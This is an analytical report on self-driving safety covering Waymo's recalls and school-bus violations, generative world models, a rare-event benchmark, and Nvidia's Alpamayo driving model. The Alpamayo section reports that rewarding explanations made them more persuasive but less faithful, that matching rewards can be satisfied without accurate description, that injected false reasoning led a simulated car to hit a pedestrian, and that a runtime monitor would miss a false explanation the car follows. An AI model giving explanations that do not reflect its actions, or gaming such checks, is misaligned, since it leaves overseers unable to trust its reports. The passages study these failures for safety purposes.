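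Waymo (2024) presented the recall as evidence of how seriously it takes safety. The company reported the collisions to NHTSA within four days, but its recall filing contains no test results for the repaired software and no count of later encounters with similar vehicles. Waymo submitted the filing five weeks after updating the last car. Five weeks without a repeat would be weak evidence that the fix works, because Waymo itself calls the arrangement exceptionally rare. It is also unclear whether the fix covers other vehicles that don't follow the one pulling them, such as a trailer sliding sideways. Eight months before the collisions, Cruise had recalled its software for mispredicting the motion of articulated vehicles, so other developers had public notice of a related problem.

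An empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map to separate it from the drivable surface. The pole was also in the car's intended path. The perception system had given it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Nothing else near the pole caused the car to steer clear.

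The software had therefore detected the pole but assigned it too little importance. A detector for unfamiliar objects would probably not have helped, because utility poles are common. Waymo's earlier record was also misleading. In 2020 Schwall and colleagues had reported that Waymo's cars completely avoided some common types of crash, including collisions with fixed objects, but their data did not contain this combination of conditions.

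Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The software change is more likely to help in new places, since a map correction works only where someone has recorded the road edge correctly. As in the pickup case, Waymo gave no results from later encounters. It filed the report four days after the last car received the fix, too soon to know whether the fix would last.

Waymo took much longer to fix the problem of its vehicles hitting gates and chains. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, which included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. It then asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. The first of them took place 23 months before Waymo began releasing the software it later named as the remedy.

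Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem through its own safety processes and was working on updates when the investigation began. This may be true, but the filing doesn't say when Waymo discovered the problem. If Waymo did know, its cars were driving with a known hazard, and the filing mentions no restriction on where they could go in the meantime. The low severity of the collisions may explain the pace of the fix.

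Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them. That explanation covers both perception and planning, so outsiders cannot tell which part needed repair. The pole fix did not solve the problem, since a Waymo car hit another such barrier on 11 December 2024, six months after the fleet received the fix.

That last collision happened while Waymo was still installing the new software, and the company did not say which version the car had. If the car had the new version, the update failed to prevent at least one collision. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

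The dates offer some support for this claim. The nine additional collisions happened over about nine and a half months, or roughly one a month, and Waymo lists none for the four and a half months between the end of the update and the filing. At the earlier rate, the chance of none in that time would be e^(−4.3), or about 1.4 per cent. This is better evidence than there is for the other two repairs, but the calculation assumes that Waymo's list was complete up to the filing date and that the cars continued to encounter gates and chains as often as before.

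### What outsiders have checked

NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited the recalls for the pole and the barriers, and its own analysis of the available data. By then the agency had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to CarComplaints' *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The decision is some independent evidence that the repairs worked, because NHTSA had access to incident reports and Waymo's answers, but it does not certify that the faults are gone.

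The certification company TÜV SÜD has reviewed parts of Waymo's process. Waymo (2024) announced a review of its programme for working with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. In November 2025, it announced audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). According to EVMagz, the safety case audit used both an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for systems and software assurance.

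Audits like these can establish that Waymo has a consistent procedure, follows it and keeps evidence for its claims. This is useful because a procedure can protect people only if the company follows it. But a company can follow a sound procedure and still miss a dangerous situation, and neither set of criteria specifies how a car should respond to a chain across the road.

Waymo is the only source for its collision avoidance test results, the coverage of its scenario database and the date when it first recognised the problem with gates. An auditor could test the coverage claim by freezing the database, taking a new batch of events from the road, deciding independently which ones the database covers, and publishing the share it does not cover. This would not require publishing any proprietary scenarios.

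## Generated scenarios and reasoning models for rare events

Waiting for a fleet to encounter rare events is slow. The British developer Wayve gives an example, reported in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064 per cent of crashes involve a tree, so a fleet that crashed at the same rate would hit a tree about once every 840 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly 200 million miles.

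Developers now claim that a system can be ready for a situation that no car in the fleet has encountered. Waymo and Wayve generate such situations artificially to train and test driving software. Nvidia has developed a model that produces a written explanation of what the car should do, and why, before producing a path.

### How a world model produces a scene

A world model predicts what a car's sensors will record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. If x_t is the sensor data at step t, a_t is the car's action and c is a set of conditions that an engineer chooses, the model draws the next moment from a learned distribution:

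x_(t+1) ~ p(x | x_1, …, x_t, a_t, c)

The driving software processes this generated data as if it came from real sensors and picks its next action, which affects the data generated next. The scene therefore responds to the car, unlike a recording.

Wayve's first world model, GAIA-1, combined video, text and driving actions. The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving* (2023) reports that Wayve trained it on about 4,700 hours of driving in the UK. Its successor, GAIA-2, generates matching video for all of a car's cameras. According to Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), engineers can set the car's speed, the weather, the time of day, the lane layout, and the position and size of every other road user. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* reports that it has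 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers control the World Model by specifying the car's actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

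Developers can also use the model to test alternatives to a recorded drive, such as whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions do this poorly, because the image breaks down when the car strays too far from its original route, into views the cameras never recorded.

Waymo and Wayve present these models as development tools, not as software that runs in the car. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses its generated worlds for training on edge cases. Wayve promotes GAIA-3 mainly for evaluation. Passengers benefit only if work on the generated scenes improves the driving software.

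### Is the scene realistic where it matters?

A generated scene can look realistic but misrepresent something the driving decision depends on. For example, whether a car should enter a flooded street depends on the water's depth, which may not be visible from the surface. Still water can also reflect a lidar's laser beam away from the sensor. If the generated lidar data shows a flat, solid surface instead, driving software trained in the simulation could learn to treat floodwater as road.

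Engineers can measure realism by running the driving software f on a real recording x and on a generated copy x̂, then comparing the two paths it produces:

gap = D(f(x), f(x̂))

Here D is a distance between paths. A small gap means the differences between the real and generated data hardly affect the driving. But the test needs a real recording, so it cannot check the unrecorded scenes that make world models attractive. Developers therefore have to assume that a model that is accurate for rain and roadworks is also accurate for tornadoes.

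Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with data for all the car's sensors, so Waymo can use someone else's video of a rare event in place of a recording from its fleet. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism. However, the model generates the lidar data, and Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how realistic any of the scenes are.

Wayve makes a stronger claim. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, in early studies, results from tests in GAIA-3 closely mirrored those from real driving, and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. That fall is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could be from 50 per cent to 10 or from 5 per cent to 1. To judge how well the results match, outsiders would need to know which situations Wayve compared, because agreement in everyday traffic is weak evidence of agreement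 in rare events.

In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate generative AI as poor on both accuracy and coverage of rare events, and real driving as "good" on accuracy and "limited" on coverage. These ratings are their judgement, not measurements. Their main reason for the low rating of generative AI is that generators depend on real data and so have the same gaps. Waymo counters that Genie 3 learned from far more than driving data. That is a good reply for elephants and tornadoes, which people like to film, but it is less convincing for the scene behind Waymo's 2024 recall, a utility pole in an alley with no kerb, which few people would film.

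### Who thinks of the scene?

An engineer could now generate that alley, or a pickup being towed at an odd angle, from a short description. Before the collisions, though, someone would have had to think of these situations, and the gaps Waymo found in its own scenario database suggest that people often don't.

A program can search instead, but it cannot try every combination of settings. Twenty settings with ten possible values each give 10^20 combinations, which would take 10^14 days to test at a million simulations a day. The search therefore needs guidance, such as a score that rises as the car comes closer to hitting something. A search guided by that score would find near misses but overlook a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without coming near a child, unless engineers had also built that rule into the score.

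The fleet still has to encounter an unanticipated situation first, but world models become more useful once engineers know what to simulate. One of Waymo's demonstrations begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then switches to generated data. From one such event, engineers could create hundreds of versions with different speeds, weather and road layouts, which would help show whether a fix works in similar situations.

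A recording shows what a human driver did, but a generated scene such as the tornado has no human response to use as a reference, so someone also has to decide what the car should have done.

### Waymo's dataset of rare events

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty with real recordings in *WOD-E2E*. Their public dataset contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each for testing models that turn camera images directly into a path.

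Waymo found them by combining hand-written rules with searches by Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The rules covered categories such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris, and used labels that software had already attached to the recordings, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those miles, or 0.03 per cent of the original mileage.

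That is roughly one mile in 3,000, and engineers expect many of the selected situations, such as road closures. Situations that nobody wrote a rule or search for could still be missing, as could objects that the labelling software overlooked.

For each segment, reviewers choose the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. Reviewers then choose three, at least one of which must be a good response. They start each path at ten points and deduct two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Under these basic deductions, a path with a single safety violation would still score eight, though reviewers can deduct more when a path has several faults.

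The Rater Feedback Score then compares a model's path with these three. If s is the reviewers' score for a path, the model receives

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where m is the model's distance from that path as a multiple of the permitted margin, taking whichever is larger, the multiple along the road or the multiple across it. At speeds above about 25 mph, the margin after three seconds is four metres along the road and one metre across it. A model within the margin gets the full score. If it is 20 per cent outside the margin, a ten falls to 6.3. The calculation uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below four to four.

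These were the results that Xu and colleagues discussed in detail in 2025:

| Model | Written reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | no | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | no | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | no | 7.543 |

Poutine, the best model, produced written reasoning, but so did AutoVLA, which barely beat a small model that produced none. Poutine's lead may also come from its training, which rewarded it for the Rater Feedback Score itself, while AutoVLA's training rewarded closeness to the path the car had driven. The models also learned from different datasets. The table therefore cannot show how much the reasoning contributed.

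An average near eight can also hide serious failures, because even the worst driving scores four. A model would average 7.99 if it scored about 8.4 in nine scenes out of ten and four in the tenth for driving the wrong way. The test is also "open-loop", meaning that the model proposes a path but never controls the car. Like Tesla's shadow mode, the test therefore cannot reveal gradual drift.

### From images to an explanation to a path

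Nvidia's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which combines image processing, text and driving in one system. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a version that uses images from two front-facing cameras and data on the car's recent motion. The model converts the images into tokens, the numerical units that language models process, and generates a short explanation such as "nudge right to avoid construction barriers". Nvidia calls this explanation a "chain of causation" because it is meant to connect a driving decision with its causes.

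A separate component, the action expert, then produces the path. It starts with random numbers z and improves them in five steps:

z ← z + 0.2·v(z, h)

Here h is the language model's internal record of the scene and the explanation, and v is the direction in which a trained network moves the numbers. The result is 64 accelerations and curvatures, one of each for every tenth of a second, from which software calculates the car's path.

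The contents of h, the model's internal record, are central to the dispute over reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) notes that the action expert has access to the full record, including both images and words. The path can therefore depend directly on the images and not on the explanation.

To train the model to explain its driving, Nvidia labelled 700,000 video segments with driving decisions and the causes visible beforehand. The decisions come from a fixed list that includes yielding, changing lanes and pulling over, but not reversing. In later training, the model gets a reward when its explanation matches its path, but none if the explanation contains no decision from the list. This keeps explanations concrete, but it could discourage unusual responses in situations that require them.

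The time available also limits how much the model can reason. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful Nvidia graphics processor, just within the usual limit of about 100. Generating the 40-token explanation takes 70 of those milliseconds, so an explanation twice as long would bring the total to about 169.

### Nvidia's own tests

In the open-loop test on difficult scenes, Nvidia compared three versions of a small model. Each version proposed six paths per scene and was scored only on the one closest to the human driver's. The average error over about six seconds was 0.994 metres for the version that produced only paths, 0.928 for one that also named the manoeuvre, and 0.868 for the one that gave reasons. Naming the manoeuvre accounted for about half of the improvement. But a car can follow only one path, and in another test the path a model rated most likely was about two metres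 off.

The closed-loop test, in which the model controlled a simulated car, used 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11 per cent of scenarios instead of 17 per cent, an improvement larger than the stated margins of error. Nvidia also reports a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters with other road users, but this was a fall from 4 per cent of scenarios to 3 per cent, or about one scenario, which is smaller than the margins of error of two to three percentage points. When Nvidia counted only close encounters for which the car was responsible, the average distance between failures rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

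In the simulator, other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did. Nvidia also excluded failures that happened more than four metres from the recorded path, where the images became unreliable. A car that swerves hard around an unexpected obstacle could easily go that far.

Another experiment tested whether the explanations matched the driving. Nvidia first trained a model to imitate examples, then added rewards one at a time.

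| Training | Grade for explanation (0–5) | Match between explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Added reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Added reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of explanations made them more persuasive but less accurate as descriptions of what the car would do. Nvidia addressed this by also rewarding explanations that matched the car's planned path, which improved accuracy by this measure. But a simple rule-based comparison determined the reward, and a model can learn to satisfy such a rule without describing the path accurately. A match also does not prove that the explanation caused the path, since the model could produce each separately from the images.

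Nvidia also drove the model in a test vehicle on city streets and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. The description doesn't include mileage, so it shows that the model can run in a car but not how often it fails.

### Does the explanation control the car?

To test whether the explanation affects the path, two independent groups changed the explanation and kept the images the same. If it does, the path should change with the explanation's meaning.

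*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber AV Labs, used the CARLA simulator to test the first Alpamayo model, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and ORION, a research model from another group. On an empty road, the researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 an explanation that mentioned a stopped car. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. An instruction to accelerate made the model plan to go slightly farther. As a check, the researchers reinserted the model's own explanation, and this changed nothing.

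ORION's explanations usually agreed with its driving, but their meaning had little effect on what it planned to do. One explanation reduced the distance the model planned to travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Comparing the explanations only with ORION's actions would have made them look trustworthy.

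The closer connection between Alpamayo 1.5's explanations and its driving is useful but also dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave the model a false explanation that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model produced its own explanation. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the false explanation led to a crash in three of four trials. A stopped car in the lane was prominent enough for the model to stop despite the false explanation.

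The model can also make such errors on its own. On a quiet suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its explanations with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. CARLA's artificial images differ from Alpamayo's training data, so Nguyen and colleagues regard the measured effects as upper limits. But reasoning is supposed to help with unfamiliar input such as these images.

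Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used 349 real driving events in the format that Alpamayo expects. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved its planned path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the connection between explanation and path is weak, whereas Nguyen and colleagues call it strong. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that the meaning of the explanation matters in Alpamayo 1.5, and clear, familiar images would be expected to reduce the influence of the words. Removing all vision is also an extreme comparison, and an effect a fifth as large could still put a car in the wrong place.

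Manalu and colleagues also edited key objects out of the images. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is encouraging, but the path did not always change when the explanation did. In one example, the explanation changed from describing a nudge to the right to describing a nudge to the left, while the path stayed roughly the same.

When Alpamayo 1.5's unaltered explanation specified left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo because it uses only the end of the path, and a car that nudges left around an obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane by then. Bends in the road could also affect the result. Comparing the explanation with the whole path would show how much of the mismatch is real.

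Both groups found that meaning had a weaker effect in the first Alpamayo model. Manalu and colleagues say that the version they tested had not received the reward-based training, so its results do not contradict Nvidia's figure of 0.85. The results suggest that such training strengthens the connection. Developers could also check for mismatches between the explanation and the car's actions during the drive, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a runtime monitor that does this. But the monitor would not detect a false explanation that the car follows, as in the crashes with the pedestrian.

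Unreliable explanations can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problem. Suppose a car stops for no reason and its explanation mentions a pedestrian who was not there. Engineers might add training images of empty pavements, even though the car stopped because it misread a shadow. To find the cause, they would have to change the explanation and the image separately, as these researchers did, and see which change alters the car's planned path.

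## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In November 2025 Waymo corrected a fault that had led its cars to drive past stopped school buses, but they continued to do so. The case is unusually well documented because the school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of the incidents.

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a hinged sign on the driver's side. The rule protects children who may be crossing the road where drivers cannot yet see them.

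### How an update created the fault

Waymo described the fault in a recall report filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars already had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

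This was a regression, because the behaviour appeared only after an update to a different part of the software. As a hypothetical example, a car might move when it estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old prediction method gave 20 per cent for a stopped school bus and the new one gives 60, the car will now drive off, even though nobody has changed the rule for moving. The new method could still be more accurate on average. Waymo's remedy was to give staying stopped for the bus priority over clearing the way.

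The recalled fault was in how the software responded to a school bus. The software had recognised the bus and had stopped or begun to stop, so more training images of school buses would not have helped. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably have found nothing unusual either. Waymo's published collision tests were poorly suited to catching the fault because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a collision. Waymo did not say in the recall report whether its release tests included a car waiting at a school bus.

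### Who noticed the problem

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company says that it found the event through field monitoring, which is its own search of fleet data, and that nobody issued a citation. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing buses with extended stop arms, and traced the fault to the new release.

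Meanwhile, on 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September, the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's first known event was on the same date, but Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph rather than stopping, so these may be two separate incidents. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

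The Atlanta incident also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its bus footage. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police official says the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo cars. The bus cameras had recorded the violations, however, and the district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, in these cases Waymo.

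Waymo can therefore reasonably claim to have diagnosed this particular fault itself. It is less clear whether its monitoring found the wider problem first, because the company has said only which month its engineers identified the fault, and not whether this was before or after NHTSA contacted it about Atlanta.

### Nineteen incidents and twelve citations

By 14 November the district had video of 19 violations since the school year began on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the recalled fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of the Austin violations therefore had another cause, or Waymo did not connect them with the fault. The number is higher if any of the 12 citations came from another city.

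The dates suggest how much the other causes mattered. If all seven remaining violations happened before 25 September, Austin had about 1.3 violations a week before the first citation that Waymo attributes to the fault, and about 1.7 a week from then until mid-November. In that case, the faulty release made an existing problem somewhat worse, and removing the fault would leave most of the problem in place. If some of the seven happened later, other causes were operating alongside the fault. The numbers are small, but the August release is unlikely to explain all the violations.

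Atlanta's records also suggest that violations began before the release that Waymo blames. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that schools there had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before that release.

The cars' behaviour also varied. The recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved on too soon, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some cars in the Austin videos did not stop at all. In those cases, the software may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or recognised them and applied the wrong rule. An outsider cannot tell which from bus camera footage.

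*Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its car in Atlanta could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. This is plausible for a car that approached from the right, since the stop arm is on the left. It does not explain the whole manoeuvre, because the car then drove past the extended arm on the other side. By that point, stopping beside the bus might have created a different hazard. To fix this case, the car would need to infer from a stationary school bus, or from children getting off, that it should wait even when it cannot see the signals.

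### Repairs and further violations

Waymo said several times that it had dealt with the problem. When NHTSA announced its investigation on 20 October, the company said that some software fixes were in place and more were coming, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The fixes already in place must have been different from the recall remedy, which Waymo's safety committee did not approve until 30 October. The committee chose a hotfix, an update outside the usual release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

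Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, says the company assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Five more violations followed. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. Both Waymo's assurance and the lawyers' conclusion were premature. The hotfix only began to reach cars on 5 November, and Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November. All five violations took place by 14 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

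Violations after 17 November are better evidence of whether the repair worked. The table combines Waymo's dates with those in the district's letter, the CBS report and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

| Step taken by Waymo | Later violations in Austin | District's total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November: begins installing the hotfix | Five by 14 November | 19 |
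| 17 November: finishes installing it | 1 December | 20 |
| 10 December: files the recall report | 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January | 24 |

In the 1 December violation, students were boarding and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The car therefore had ample time to register the signals. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos counted by then.

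A violation on 14 January was the sixth since the hotfix. If the holidays took up three weeks, there were about five school weeks between 17 November and that date, so the rate was still roughly one a week. The earlier average of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of six or fewer, so these figures cannot show that the hotfix reduced violations in Austin. They can't rule out a reduction either, because the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus may have changed.

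Waymo could also have kept its cars away from the buses while it worked on the problem. The district asked it to stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours a day. This would have temporarily restricted the ODD. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, followed up on the request in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times, had a suitable fix and planned a recall. Waymo refused the district's request but decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

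### Recording the buses' signals

In December Waymo collected data on the district's buses. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that he had offered his buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session took four hours. School Transportation News dates it to early December, but Hafezizadeh says that two or three more violations followed, which fits a date nearer the middle of the month, given the dates above.

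Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the session covered "various light patterns and conditions". Such recordings could help software distinguish a bus with active signals from a parked one, and using several manufacturers' buses guards against learning the lights of only one model. However, they would do little to correct software that recognises the signals but then treats the car as being in the way. The choice of data therefore suggests that by December Waymo was also working on recognition, a different problem from the one in its recall report.

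A parking lot is convenient for recording the lights from many angles, but it lacks the things that make the task difficult on a road, such as vehicles that block the view and traffic moving past the bus. It is also unclear how quickly Waymo could turn the recordings into new software. Violations soon after the session therefore don't prove the data was useless, because the cars on the road may not yet have had software that used it.

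The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, as saying that "the Waymos were not learning". He contrasted them with human drivers, about 98 per cent of whom did not receive a second citation during the first semester. This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its cars together meet far more stopped buses than one person does. A person may meet only a few after a first citation. If that person had a 1 per cent chance of passing each bus illegally and met two more, the chance of no second violation would be 98 per cent without any learning. Waymo would therefore receive repeat citations even if each of its cars drove as well as that person.

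Pickford's complaint still counts against the claim that a whole fleet learns from each surprise. At most one human driver learns from a citation, but Waymo's cars all run the company's software, so a fix should improve all of them. Yet by mid-January the company had received citations for more than 20 instances of the same basic violation.

### The question asked on 12 January

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary but gives the most detailed public account of a violation after the repair. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road has two lanes in each direction plus a left-turn lane, and no central divider.

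An empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer arrived, another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the car's right. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

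The car's first response was correct, and better than that of the drivers around it. Detection also succeeded, because the car detected that it might need help. The response failed when the remote agent gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. The recall remedy was designed to prevent a car from leaving because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus, so the remedy could have worked as intended on 12 January without preventing this violation.

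Several changes might have prevented it. If the software had been better at recognising strobing lights and stop arms, the car might not have needed an agent's answer, and the data collected in December could help improve that recognition. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm that a car may pass a school bus, or keep the car stationary while its sensors still detect an extended stop arm. The stop-arm rule would work only if the software could recognise the arm reliably, and the question sent to the agent suggests that the software could not classify the signals as a whole with confidence. The NTSB has not published how long the agent took to answer or what the agent could see, and it has yet to determine the probable cause.

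Regulators had already seen that remote assistance could be part of the problem. Forty days before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played at stopped school buses and which criteria the software or a remote agent used to decide that a car could proceed.

The fix for the recalled fault thus did not cover every way a car could end up passing a stopped school bus. These include a decision to clear the way, signals hidden from view, a wrong answer from a remote agent and, possibly, a failure to recognise visible signals. Each needs its own repair and test. The fix could also have caused the opposite error, in which a car stays put when it should make room for a bus or an ambulance. Waymo has not published how often that happens.

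### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is not a finding that the remedy failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy.

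The fact that most incidents came after the repair is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the period since the repair is much longer than the period between the faulty release and the repair. If NHTSA's count covers nine school weeks before 17 November 2025 and 35 afterwards, the weekly rate could have fallen by as much as 74 per cent and most incidents would still have come after the repair. Outsiders would need the dates and the total to judge the fall. NHTSA's public summary gives neither, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Bot Mutiny says the agency lists eight citations from Austin but treats Waymo's own count and the overall total as confidential.

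Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If this is accurate, it is good evidence that something has improved. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and when the query opened. At Austin's winter rate of about one violation a week, the district would have issued about 20 citations in that time. By the 3/n rule, no citations in 20 weeks suggests a true rate below about 0.15 a week, provided that the cars met school buses about as often as before and that the district kept using its cameras and issuing citations as before.

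The November hotfix would not explain any improvement, though, because the citations continued for weeks after Waymo installed it. Later changes, perhaps including ones based on the December recordings, would be a better explanation. Waymo has not said which changes it made or when.

Citations also cover only some incidents. The first event that Waymo connected with the fault produced no citation, and a district without cameras on its buses may never learn of a violation. NHTSA's confidential figures may include events that only Waymo recorded. If all incidents had stopped in March, not just citations, the majority that came after the repair would have occurred within about 15 school weeks. Assuming the same nine weeks before the repair, the weekly rate over those 15 weeks could have fallen by no more than 40 per cent. The two statements can both be true, but together they would mean that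 the original remedy did less than Waymo claimed.

### Comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The 12 January incident offers some support for this, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the NTSB counted only the vehicles that passed, and working out how often human drivers fail to stop also requires the number that stopped.

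By mid-January, Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers since the school year began, and Waymo's 24 made up about a third of 1 per cent. To have done better than the average driver, Waymo's cars must have made up more than that share of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Nobody has published that figure, and it would not test the claim about the updated software, because most of Waymo's 24 violations came before the repair.

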